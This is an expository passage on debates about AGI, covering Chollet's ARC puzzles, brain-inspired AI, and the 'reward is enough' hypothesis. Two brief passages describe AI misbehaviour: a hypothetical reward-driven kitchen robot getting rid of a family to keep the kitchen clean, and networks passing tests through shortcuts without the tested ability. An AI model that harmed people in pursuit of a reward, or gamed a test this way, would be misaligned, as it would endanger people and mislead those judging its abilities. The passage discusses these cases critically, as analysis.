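Lake, Ullman and two other cognitive scientists raised a more specific objection in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which listed abilities that people use to learn quickly but that most neural networks lacked.

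Two of these appear in infancy. Babies expect objects to persist and to be solid, which Lake and colleagues called intuitive physics. They also understand that other people have goals, which is intuitive psychology. This lets a child who watches someone play a game work out which objects are good and which are dangerous. The other abilities concern learning itself. People build causal models, or ideas about what produces the things they see. They also form new concepts by combining parts they already know, which is called compositionality. Someone who knows about wheels and handlebars can make sense of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle after seeing one example. Finally, people get better at learning with practice, because each task helps with the next.

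Their best example was *Frostbite*, one of the 49 Atari games in DeepMind's 2015 study. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and has to get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours of play, DQN reached less than 10 per cent of the professional tester's level. A later version reached 83 per cent, but after its first two hours it was still below 3.5 per cent, and random play gets about 1.5 per cent. Two of the scientists, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, then tried the game. Each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practised for at most 20 minutes. Their best scores were 7,810 and 6,710, against the tester's average of 4,335. The test was informal, had only two players, and compared their best scores with someone else's average, but the gap between 20 minutes and 924 hours of practice is far too large for that to matter.

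People can also change their goals. Someone who has learned *Frostbite* can try to get the lowest possible score, touch every ice floe exactly once, or beat a friend by just a few points. DQN's network stores estimates of only one reward, so it needs more training to pursue a new goal.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because DQN starts from nothing, while a person has years of experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like a person needs some equivalent of that background.

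### Marcus and the last binary digit

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was harsher. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) set out ten concerns, beginning with how much data the method needs. If you hear that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21, you know at once whether you have one. Deep learning, he wrote, had no mechanism for learning from such a definition, and worked best with thousands or even billions of examples.

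He also thought that what the networks learned was shallow. A video of DQN playing *Breakout* had persuaded many viewers that the program had grasped the idea of tunnelling through the wall. But when researchers at the company Vicarious tested one of DQN's more efficient successors on slightly altered versions of the game, it failed if they moved the bat to a different height or put a new wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found a similar weakness in 16 models that answered questions about short passages. When they added a misleading sentence to each passage, the models' average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

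Marcus traced these failures to one cause, which he had demonstrated in 1997 with a simple experiment. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, but showed them only even numbers. The networks copied other even numbers correctly and failed on every odd one. Given 1111 (15), a network would return 1110 (14). Every number in the training set had ended in 0, so the network had learned to always output 0 as the last digit. A person sees the rule "copy the input" and applies it to any number. Marcus argued that deep learning could fill in the gaps between its training examples but could not reliably go beyond them, and that AGI would need something else, probably the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

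He proposed tougher tests, including a robot that could assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions and a program for which learning one shooting game would help with another. Like Legg's 2011 milestone, the second test ruled out systems such as DQN that learned each game separately.

### DeepMind's reply

Nineteen DeepMind researchers, including Legg and Hassabis, answered the cognitive scientists in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett et al., 2017). They accepted nearly the whole list of ingredients but wanted machines to learn them. Engineers can program in some physics and psychology because scientists have long studied both. Nobody has a comparable theory of ice skating or Japanese cuisine, and an agent in the real world might need to know about either.

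Botvinick and colleagues also had a good answer about starting from scratch. Lake and two colleagues had built a program that could learn a new handwritten character from a single example, but they had designed it to represent characters as sequences of pen strokes. DeepMind's researchers had a neural network that could produce plausible new versions of a character it had seen once, but only after extensive training on other characters, which Lake and colleagues counted as a weakness. Botvinick and colleagues replied that the stroke model also depended on a great deal of earlier experience, that of the people who designed it. Unlike the stroke model, their own network could be applied to pictures of faces without any changes.

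The two groups' views were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Lake and colleagues had said they were agnostic about whether the ingredients should be innate or learned, and Botvinick and colleagues were willing to build in general assumptions, for example that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. They disagreed mainly about how far learning could get without detailed human design.

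One test of this is a list Marcus made of questions that people answer without any training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He wrote that deep learning seemed to have little to offer on them. He also saw no advance towards open-ended reasoning in networks that learn by predicting the next frame of a film. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word, now answer such questions easily and can use a word like "schmister" after reading one definition. Nobody wrote the relevant physics or psychology into them by hand, so on this point the evidence supports DeepMind's researchers. But it doesn't vindicate their plan for agents that build their own models of the world, because language models got most of their knowledge from text that people had written.

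The critics were right about other things. Prior knowledge turned out to be the key to learning new tasks quickly, as Lake and colleagues had said. Large models also still need a great deal of data; developers train them on trillions of words, thousands of times more than a person hears in a lifetime. And many systems now use ordinary programs such as calculators and proof checkers for exact work, a loose version of the mixture Marcus wanted. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus still forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

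### From one success to general ability

Brooks, the robot builder, thought people misjudged AI because they treated it like a person. His essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Someone who can describe the picture can also tell you what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether a three-month-old could play. A captioning program of 2017 could do none of this. Brooks said we confuse performance with competence when we see a machine do one thing well and assume it has all the other abilities a person who did it would have.

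Brooks also warned against assuming that past growth will continue. The music storage on a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate a 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year held 256, because few people wanted to carry more music than that. He considered the success of deep learning an isolated event, 30 years in the making, and knew of no law for predicting when the next one would come. The other "sins" he listed included treating future AI as magic with no limits and forgetting how slowly factories and households replace their equipment.

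Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a closely related argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She described four fallacies, the most important of which is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Journalists and companies had called Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 steps towards general intelligence. Dreyfus had complained about the same habit in the 1960s.

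The other three help explain why the habit is so tempting:

- People assume that what is hard for them is hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but charades, which children can play, was far beyond any program of the time.
- Researchers describe programs with words like "learn", "understand" and "goal", then half believe them. In 1976 Drew McDermott advised anyone who had named a piece of code UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether it still seemed to understand anything.
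- Most AI researchers assume that a mind can do without a body, though Mitchell cites evidence that people build even abstract concepts on sensing, moving and feeling.

Mitchell also described how a program can do well on a test without having the ability the test is named after. A network often learns a shortcut, an accidental pattern in the data that gives the right answers. It can then beat people on a "reading comprehension" test even though it understands the text poorly.

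These arguments show that a narrow success doesn't by itself mean that AGI is closer, but they can't show that any particular success is a dead end. Of Mitchell's examples, Deep Blue and Watson led to little that was general, while GPT-3's descendants are the most general AI systems anyone has built. Breadth was better evidence of this difference at the time than skill at any one task, because a single GPT-3 network could translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

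Brooks, unusually, attached dates to his sceptical forecasts. He published a long table of them on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. One was that AI researchers would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts the arrival of language models in 2023 as a success, though he admits he had no idea that they would be the next big thing. That is generous, since language models are deep learning. When ChatGPT appeared, he said that people were once again misjudging a demo and that language models "may find a niche" (Slashdot, *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots*, 2023). They are now used well beyond a niche, and today's models can answer all of his Frisbee questions.

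His forecasts about the physical world have done much better. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, found in July that no robot could reliably help an old person out of bed, wash them or take them to the toilet. He knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any ordinary home, with its steps and clutter. Waymo ran driverless taxis in five major American cities in 2025 and expected to double that number in 2026, but staff still gave the cars instructions when they got stuck, and gig workers shut doors that passengers had left open. Many of these forecasts give only a "no earlier than" year, so they can fail only if the event happens before then. But many companies had promised that it would, and several carmakers had named 2020 as the year of the self-driving car.

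### Are people generally intelligent?

In December 2025 LeCun objected to the goal itself, saying in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence because human intelligence is extremely specialised. He argued that people are good at getting around the physical world and dealing with each other, but bad at many other things, including chess. In his view, they think their intelligence is general only because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them.

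Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but that the design of a general system could in principle let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought that brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

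LeCun thought that they were disagreeing largely about vocabulary, but he backed up his side with a calculation. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain. Suppose each one is either on or off. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible images, or about 10^301,030. A simple visual task sorts these into "yes" and "no", and since each image can go either way, the number of possible tasks is

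2^(10^301,030)

If the brain has 10¹⁴ connections and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits to describe, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. Even if each did a different task, they would cover almost none of the possible tasks.

The arithmetic is right, but by that standard even a computer built from every atom in the observable universe would not be general, because it would also miss nearly all of those tasks. Almost all of the tasks are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern to learn, and nobody needs a machine that can do them. Legg and Hutter's reply to the "no free lunch" argument applies here too. DeepMind's plan requires a machine that can do what people can do, including science, and LeCun didn't claim that this was impossible.

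His stronger argument was that the brain, even with unlimited pens and paper, would be hopelessly inefficient at most computations. Hassabis judged a system by what it could learn with enough time and memory, which is a very easy standard to meet. A program that tried every possible rule in turn would meet it, but like AIXI it would be useless in practice. Engineers need to know how fast a system learns the things people care about.

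LeCun's argument doesn't imply a date for human-level AI, but it does suggest that machines will acquire abilities in a different order and in different proportions from people. This has been true so far. The models of 2026 are superhuman at some kinds of mathematics, while robots struggle with housework. Hassabis could accept all of that and still call the human mind general.

### Chollet's puzzles

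Chollet tried to measure how fast a system learns. He was already sceptical of deep learning, and in December 2017, in a remark that Marcus quotes, he said that it had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy it. With enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, a system can become very good at a task and remain unable to cope with anything new. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, its score on one task is

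generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The top line measures how far the task differs from what the system has encountered before. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has learned from since. A full score averages this over many tasks.

The game results look different on this measure. Suppose DQN and a person reach the same level in a game, DQN after 924 hours and the person after two. Counting only experience, the person is 462 times more efficient. But the person already knew a lot about objects and goals. If that knowledge is worth another 100 hours of play, the denominators are 924 and 102, and the person's advantage falls to about nine times. This formalizes the reviewer's objection about *Frostbite*. Chollet's full version counts priors and experience in bits of information instead of hours, but nobody knows how to count either for a person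 or a large language model.

He therefore designed a test that holds them roughly constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Here is a small example, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

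```
Before           After

. G G G .        . G G G .
. G . G .   →    . G Y G .
. G G G .        . G G G .

. G G G .        . G G G .
. G . . .   →    . G . . .
. G G G .        . G G G .
```

The rule is to colour in any space that green squares enclose. The second shape has a gap, so it stays unfilled. Most people would still know what to do if the new grid contained a large, irregular loop and several broken ones. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, counting, shapes and goals, not language or specialised knowledge. These ideas overlap with the infant abilities on Lake and colleagues' list. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private, so memorising the published ones doesn't help much.

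Deep learning systems did poorly on ARC for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved around 20 per cent of the private puzzles, mainly by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent on a similar hidden set. That December OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when it used about 172 times as much computation.

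Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. The result also exposed a gap in his definition. His formula counts knowledge and experience against a system, but not computing time, so o3 could make up for slow insight by trying a great many ideas.

Chollet's best argument for emphasizing efficiency is that the world keeps producing new problems, for which large amounts of data don't exist. Without such problems, efficiency would matter less to someone who wants AI to do useful work, because a system that needed a thousand lifetimes of data to learn every existing job could still do those jobs. Scientific research consists almost entirely of new problems, so his test is particularly relevant to DeepMind, which wanted general intelligence mainly for science.

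His group has since released harder puzzles and, in 2026, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. Chollet has said he will accept that AGI exists when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, so there is a stated end point, even though a critic could say he keeps changing the test.

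## 2017 to 2026: Whether the brain and reward are good enough guides

DeepMind's founders started with two guides, expecting the brain to suggest algorithms and reward to give a machine something to learn from. The sceptics of 2015 to 2021 mostly argued that general intelligence was far away. They could be wrong even if both guides were poor, since another method might achieve it sooner.

### What the brain was supposed to supply

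The 2017 review by Hassabis and three colleagues makes the fullest case for studying the brain. They expected two benefits. The first was inspiration, when a discovery about the brain suggests a new algorithm. The second was validation. If an algorithm works only moderately well, and biologists then find that it is central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to keep improving it.

Hassabis et al. still wanted the brain's algorithms rather than its wiring, and history gave them good examples. The rule that spreads values down the corridor, called temporal-difference learning, grew out of research on animals. If a dog learns that a bell means food, and then that a light means the bell, it will respond to the light even if food has never directly followed the light, because the bell's value has passed back to it. The filters in networks that process images also came from recordings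 of the visual cortex of mammals. But Hassabis et al. counted psychology as neuroscience, which makes the record look better than it is, because the experiment with the dog requires no knowledge of neurons.

Backpropagation is an awkward case for the validation argument. It trains almost every modern network, yet neuroscientists long doubted that a brain could use it. It seemed to require return connections that exactly mirror the forward ones. It also adjusts each connection using information about errors many layers away, while a real synapse changes mainly according to the activity of the two cells it joins. A laboratory that used only algorithms biologists had approved would have rejected the most useful one in the field. Hassabis et al. replied that both objections were weakening. Networks can still learn when the return connections are random and fixed, and some methods approximate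 backpropagation using only local information. This makes it more plausible that the brain does something similar, but researchers looked for such methods because backpropagation already worked in machines.

Hassabis et al. conceded that neuroscience had rarely given engineers a finished solution and had more often supplied questions and first leads. But they believed that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" as researchers tried to give machines intuitive physics, quick learning, transfer and planning.

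### Replay in rats and in DQN

Experience replay, which helped DQN learn Atari games, is DeepMind's best-known example of inspiration from the brain. Hassabis et al. traced it to a theory of memory in which the hippocampus records an event after a single exposure and replays it during sleep and rest. The replay gradually teaches the cortex, which learns more slowly, without letting new memories overwrite old ones. They called DQN's store of past frames "a very primitive hippocampus".

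Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for learning robots in the early 1990s, before James McClelland and colleagues published the memory theory in 1995. DeepMind's 2013 Atari paper credits Lin, though the theory may well have encouraged DeepMind to use replay.

The two kinds of replay also differ in most of their details. *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) compares the two. Much of the biological evidence comes from place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Cells that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps, so researchers can tell roughly which route the brain is replaying.

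| | Replay in the brain | Replay in DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Processed memories, often only parts of them | Stored screens, actions and rewards |
| Selection | Favours events linked to reward or fear, and perhaps weak memories | Random |
| Order | Forwards, or backwards after a reward | Separate steps in random order |
| New combinations | Yes, including shortcuts the rat never took | None |

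Backward is the efficient order for replay, as in the corridor. In rats, a larger reward strengthens backward replay. DQN replays experiences in random batches, which is less efficient but makes training more stable.

A later version of DQN was more selective about what it replayed. Hassabis et al. compared it to the hippocampus, which seems to favour rewarding events. However, the program replays the steps it predicted worst more often, and these are not always the most rewarding.

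The missing features matter most for transfer. Replaying parts of several experiences together seems to help animals generalise from one route to another. Hayes and colleagues reported that deep learning researchers had not explored this. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) adds that a program normally replays only the task it is learning, which does not help it learn the next one.

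DeepMind followed biology more closely in a method called elastic weight consolidation. A network that learns a second game usually overwrites the weights it needs for the first. In mice, some synapses grow when the animal learns a task and stay enlarged for months, and the animal forgets the task if experimenters reverse the growth. DeepMind's method similarly protects the weights that mattered most for the first game. Suppose a weight is now 0 and the second game would work best if it were 1. Training then minimises

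(w − 1)² + kw²

where k measures how much the first game depends on the weight. The best compromise is w = 1/(1 + k). If k is 10, the weight moves only to 0.09, but if k is 0.1 it moves to 0.91. The network can therefore learn the second game mostly with weights that the first one hardly needs. This is a fair example of a finding about the brain leading to a useful algorithm, though it did not solve the problem. In 2021 Hayes and colleagues still described the usual practice as training a network once, then starting again from scratch when new data arrived.

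### Dopamine cells that expect different rewards

Dopamine is a stronger example for the validation argument. In the corridor, the agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). In the mid-1990s, researchers who knew both fields noticed that some dopamine cells in the midbrain behave like this error. They fire faster when an animal gets more reward than it has learned to expect, and slower when it gets less. According to *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020), thousands of experiments have since tested and supported the idea.

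The standard rule learns only an average. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the estimate settles around 5, an amount the agent never receives. In 2017 DeepMind researchers improved their Atari programs with distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of rewards. One version keeps many estimates, some of which respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. Call the strengths of these responses α⁺ and α⁻. In this example, an estimate V stops moving on average when

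α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V

An estimate that responds equally to good and bad surprises settles at 5. One that responds four times as strongly to good surprises as to bad ones settles at 8, and one that does the reverse settles at 2. Together, the estimates describe how the rewards are spread out.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, asked whether the brain does the same. A Harvard laboratory had recorded dopamine cells in mice that received random amounts of water, in seven sizes from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each cell, the researchers found the amount that left its firing rate unchanged, which was in effect the amount the cell predicted. These amounts differed between cells by more than noise could explain, whereas they should have been about the same if the brain kept only an average. The cells that responded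 more strongly to good surprises also predicted larger rewards, as the equation implies.

The researchers also reconstructed the true spread of rewards from the firing rates, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the reconstruction assumed that the cells followed the theory. The link between a cell's optimism and its response to good surprises is better evidence, since it might easily have been absent. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported a similar pattern in single cells of the primate cortex.

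Dabney and Kurth-Nelson concluded that the finding "gives us increased confidence that AI research is on the right track". It does justify a little more confidence. But engineers already knew from Atari scores that the method worked, so the finding mainly helped neuroscientists, who got a new theory of dopamine.

### Grid cells and design choices

DeepMind's game programs lacked transfer most of all, and the brain was little help as a guide. Hassabis et al. wrote that nobody knew how people or other animals manage high-level transfer. Their most interesting lead was the grid cell, which fires when an animal is at any of many points that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor of a room. One brain-imaging study had suggested that people use a similar code for abstract categories, though Hassabis et al. warned that the idea needed much more work.

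In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported in Nature that a network could develop grid-like units by itself. They gave it speed and direction signals and trained it to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. An agent that used this network navigated virtual mazes and took shortcuts when doors opened. This seemed to show that evolution and machine learning had arrived at the same solution because it works well.

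Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged that reading in 2022. They trained a very large number of networks on the same kind of task while varying the design. Most learned to track position, but grid-like units appeared only under particular design choices, especially the shape and width of the simulated place cells used as training targets. Other researchers replied that theory could already explain which choices produce grids, which defends the mathematics but also confirms that the choices matter. If a network can do the task well without grid cells, their appearance in another network is poor evidence that the task requires them. Banino's agent still navigated well, so the critique weakens the claim about the brain more than the claim about the agent.

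### How much the transformer owes to the brain

The transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, relies on an operation called attention. For each word in a passage, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every key, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. This lets the network connect "its" with "dog" in "the dog chased its tail".

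Hassabis et al. cited attention as an example of the brain's influence on AI. Eyes move from one part of a scene to another instead of taking in everything equally, and earlier AI programs had copied this by taking a series of glimpses at a picture. Other programs used attention to look up items in memory by their content, an idea that AI researchers had taken from neuroscience in the 1980s. A 2014 translation program used attention in this way, and the transformer's designers built on that line of work.

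The transformer itself drew little on neuroscience. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) justified the design by its translation quality and training speed, without appealing to the brain. The transformer also works quite differently from human vision, which saves effort by ignoring most of a scene. A standard transformer compares every word with every other, which takes about a million comparisons for a passage of 1,000 words. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that this operation is mathematically equivalent to recall in an updated version of a 1982 model of memory, but the transformer was already in wide use by then.

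Some researchers still see neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI. In *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*, an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast with a guest who co-wrote the 2017 review, a speaker describes the field's ideas as seeds, only some of which will scale. Anthony Zador and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI still needed neuroscience, and proposed testing artificial animals against the physical skills of real ones. Studying animals is a sensible way to look for help, since robots still cope badly with ordinary homes.

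Hassabis et al. also suggested studying artificial networks with methods from neuroscience, such as recording from single units or disabling them to see what changes. Researchers now do a lot of this work, which helps people understand AI systems after training but not decide what to build.

On the whole, studying the brain has given AI researchers useful hints but poor plans. They took neural networks and the beginnings of reinforcement learning from it, mostly before DeepMind existed. The 2017 forecast has held up less well. Language models acquired much of the common sense and quick learning on its list by training on large amounts of text, with little new help from neuroscience. The founders were right that a blind search through possible designs would probably fail, but engineers could also narrow the search by keeping whatever worked.

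### A squirrel and a pebble collector

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the boldest claim for the other guide, reward. They proposed that when an agent acts in an environment, its intelligence and all the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". The four DeepMind researchers included David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

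The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel that is rewarded for avoiding hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places and remember them. It also needs some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Researchers usually study these abilities as separate problems, but for the squirrel they all serve one goal, which would also explain how they come to fit together.

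Silver and colleagues thought that almost any reward would produce general intelligence if the world was complicated enough. This is a stronger claim than saying that you can produce an ability by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding a program for each grammatical sentence. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually start a company. Legg and Hutter had measured intelligence over every computable environment, whereas Silver and colleagues thought that one rich environment could require general intelligence.

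The hypothesis is about how to understand intelligence, regardless of how an agent acquired it. Silver and colleagues also made a conjecture about how to build it, which DeepMind's plan depends on. They proposed that powerful agents learning by trial and error in rich environments will, in practice, become generally intelligent.

Sutton's older "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. It concerns which goals a reward can express, while "reward is enough" concerns which abilities result from pursuing a reward. The second claim could be true without the first, since a squirrel might become clever by looking for nuts even if no number could express a goal such as justice.

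### When a number can express a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the older hypothesis requires. They treated a goal as a ranking of possible histories, meaning records of what the agent observed and did, and of gambles between those histories. A reward can express the goal if, and only if, the ranking meets five conditions:

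- Completeness: given any two options, the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
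- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s that the first four conditions allow a number, the utility u, to represent the ranking. The fifth makes it possible to split that number into rewards:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

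Here t is one step and h is the history that follows it. This resembles the equation for values in the corridor, except that the discount γ may vary from step to step.

A strict safety-first rule breaks the continuity condition. Suppose a driverless taxi must always choose the lower risk of injury and may consider punctuality only when the risks are equal. Arriving safely and on time is best, arriving safely but ten minutes late is second, and an injury is worst. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes be exactly as good as arriving late. But any gamble with a chance of injury, however small, is worse than arriving late, and a gamble with no such chance is the best outcome, which is better than arriving late. No reward can therefore express the rule.

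An engineer might set a self-driving taxi's penalty at 1,000,000 for an injury and 1 for a ten-minute delay. The taxi will then accept any extra risk of injury below one in a million to avoid the delay. A larger injury penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it.

Probably no one wants the strict rule, since a taxi that followed it would never leave the garage. If the taxi has only a limited number of options, a large enough penalty will also rank them exactly as the rule does. So the example shows a real limit of rewards, but perhaps not a very damaging one.

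Budgets are a more practical problem. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit on some average can break both independence and continuity. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 10, while plan B earns 10 and uses 12, so the company must choose A. Then suppose it will toss a coin between its chosen plan and plan C, which earns nothing and uses 4. With A the averages are 2.5 earned and 7 used, and with B they are 5 and 8. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B, a reversal that independence does not allow.

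Other failures are easier to repair. An agent that should always do the opposite of what it did last time breaks the fifth condition, but the problem disappears if its description of the current state includes its last action.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan questioned completeness. Someone may have no common scale for comparing a walk on the beach with breakfast, or happiness with justice, but a designer who uses reward has to invent one. Two of the three work at Google DeepMind, and Abel had helped prove the theorem. They asked researchers to notice what they give up by using reward and to consider other ways of describing goals, though they did not reject reward itself.

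### Conflicting aims

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should receive a separate reward for each aim. One reason is that combining the rewards into a weighted sum can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose one driving style scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, a second scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and a third scores 4 for each. With equal weights, the two extremes score 5 and the compromise scores 4. Any other weighting raises one of the extremes above 5 and leaves the compromise at 4, so the compromise is never chosen.

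This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a single reward does not have to be one. At the end of each trip, the designer could give the lower of the two scores as the reward. The compromise would then receive a reward of 4, and the extremes would receive 0.

Vamplew and colleagues also appealed to biology. Animals have separate drives, such as those for food, water and company, and no single chemical in the brain seems to combine them all. Dopamine signals errors in predicting reward, not the reward itself. The value of food also depends on how hungry the animal is. But Silver and colleagues treat the animal's body as part of its environment, so a single reward can be larger for food when the animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution selects only for reproduction, yet produced animals with many drives. To them, this suggests that designers should build in several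 rewards from the start instead of waiting for an agent to develop its own.

Their best argument is that an agent can adjust almost at once to a change in its owner's priorities if it has learned about safety, speed and cost separately. One that has seen only the combined total has to learn again. Lake and colleagues had made a similar complaint about DQN.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) discussed another of DeepMind's examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expected it to learn to recognise dirty dishes and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov pointed out that it could also get rid of the dishes, the children and their parents. People would have to tell it beforehand what it must not do, because it cannot safely learn by trial and error not to kill anyone. This is a serious objection to building such a robot, but not to the hypothesis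 that reward is enough for intelligence, since a robot that got rid of a family to keep its kitchen clean might be very intelligent. It does show that a reward sufficient for intelligence can be far from sufficient to produce a machine that people would want.

### Could the hypothesis turn out to be false?

Glukhov also argued that reward fails to explain human behaviour. Innovators, for instance, often keep going even though the typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing. A defender of the idea can answer that they get satisfaction from the work. But if reward can mean anything that explains what someone did, no behaviour could count against the idea.

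The data scientist Herbert Roitblat made that criticism more generally. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), he called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it rested on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. He was largely right about the hypothesis, because an agent that gets the highest reward in an environment must, more or less by definition, have whatever abilities that reward requires.

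The conjecture is a stronger claim, but it is also hard to refute. If an agent fails to become intelligent, a supporter can say that the agent was too weak or its world too simple. Silver and colleagues did have some evidence from AlphaZero. Its only reward was the result of each game, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier programmers had treated as separate problems. This shows that one reward can produce many skills within a game, where the rules are fixed and a program can practise almost without limit.

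A useful test would need a time limit, because Silver and colleagues did not guarantee how much experience an agent would need. They also accepted that learning can fail in some artificial environments. Evolution is their best example of a simple goal producing intelligence, but it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals.

A reward also carries very little information. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million training games, and each result, a win or a loss, carried at most one bit. Together the results come to about 3.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph. Silver and colleagues replied that an agent can learn from much more than its reward. It can predict what it will see next, watch other agents, and use its later estimates to correct earlier ones. AlphaGo Zero, for example, also learned from the moves its search preferred. This answers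 the objection, but it makes the title "Reward Is Enough" less accurate, because most of the information then comes from sources other than the reward.

Silver and colleagues also considered alternatives to reward. In their view, prediction could not be enough, because it doesn't tell an agent what to do, and learning from human examples would mostly reproduce what people already know. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions of intelligence, including reward optimisation, and settles on the ability to predict the future combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Because it includes benefit, this definition is not very far from Silver and colleagues' view.

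Reward has proved a good guide to improving a skill wherever someone can score the results and practice takes few resources. It is also a flexible way to specify goals, though it has limits, which Bowling and colleagues have defined precisely. It remains unproven as a complete recipe for general intelligence. By 2026, no agent trained from scratch on reward alone had acquired anything close to a person's range of abilities. The systems with the widest range first learned to predict human text, and their developers trained them with reward only afterwards.

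## 2018 to 2026: Language models become general first, and reinforcement learning returns

In 2018, OpenAI released GPT, an early example of the language models that would come to handle more kinds of tasks than DeepMind's agents. Over the next two years, the largest of these models grew from about 100 million weights to 17 billion, and each increase made them better at a wider range of tasks.

### The falling price of computation

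In March 2019 Richard Sutton, who later co-wrote "Reward is enough", offered a general explanation for this sort of success. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that over 70 years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (Sutton, 2019).

His argument starts from the falling price of computing. If it halves every two years, the same money buys about 1,000 times as much computation after 20 years. But a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers tend to treat computation as fixed and improve their programs by adding what people know about the problem. This works at first, and researchers enjoy it. Later the benefit levels off, and the added knowledge often complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Eventually a simpler method running on a bigger computer performs better.

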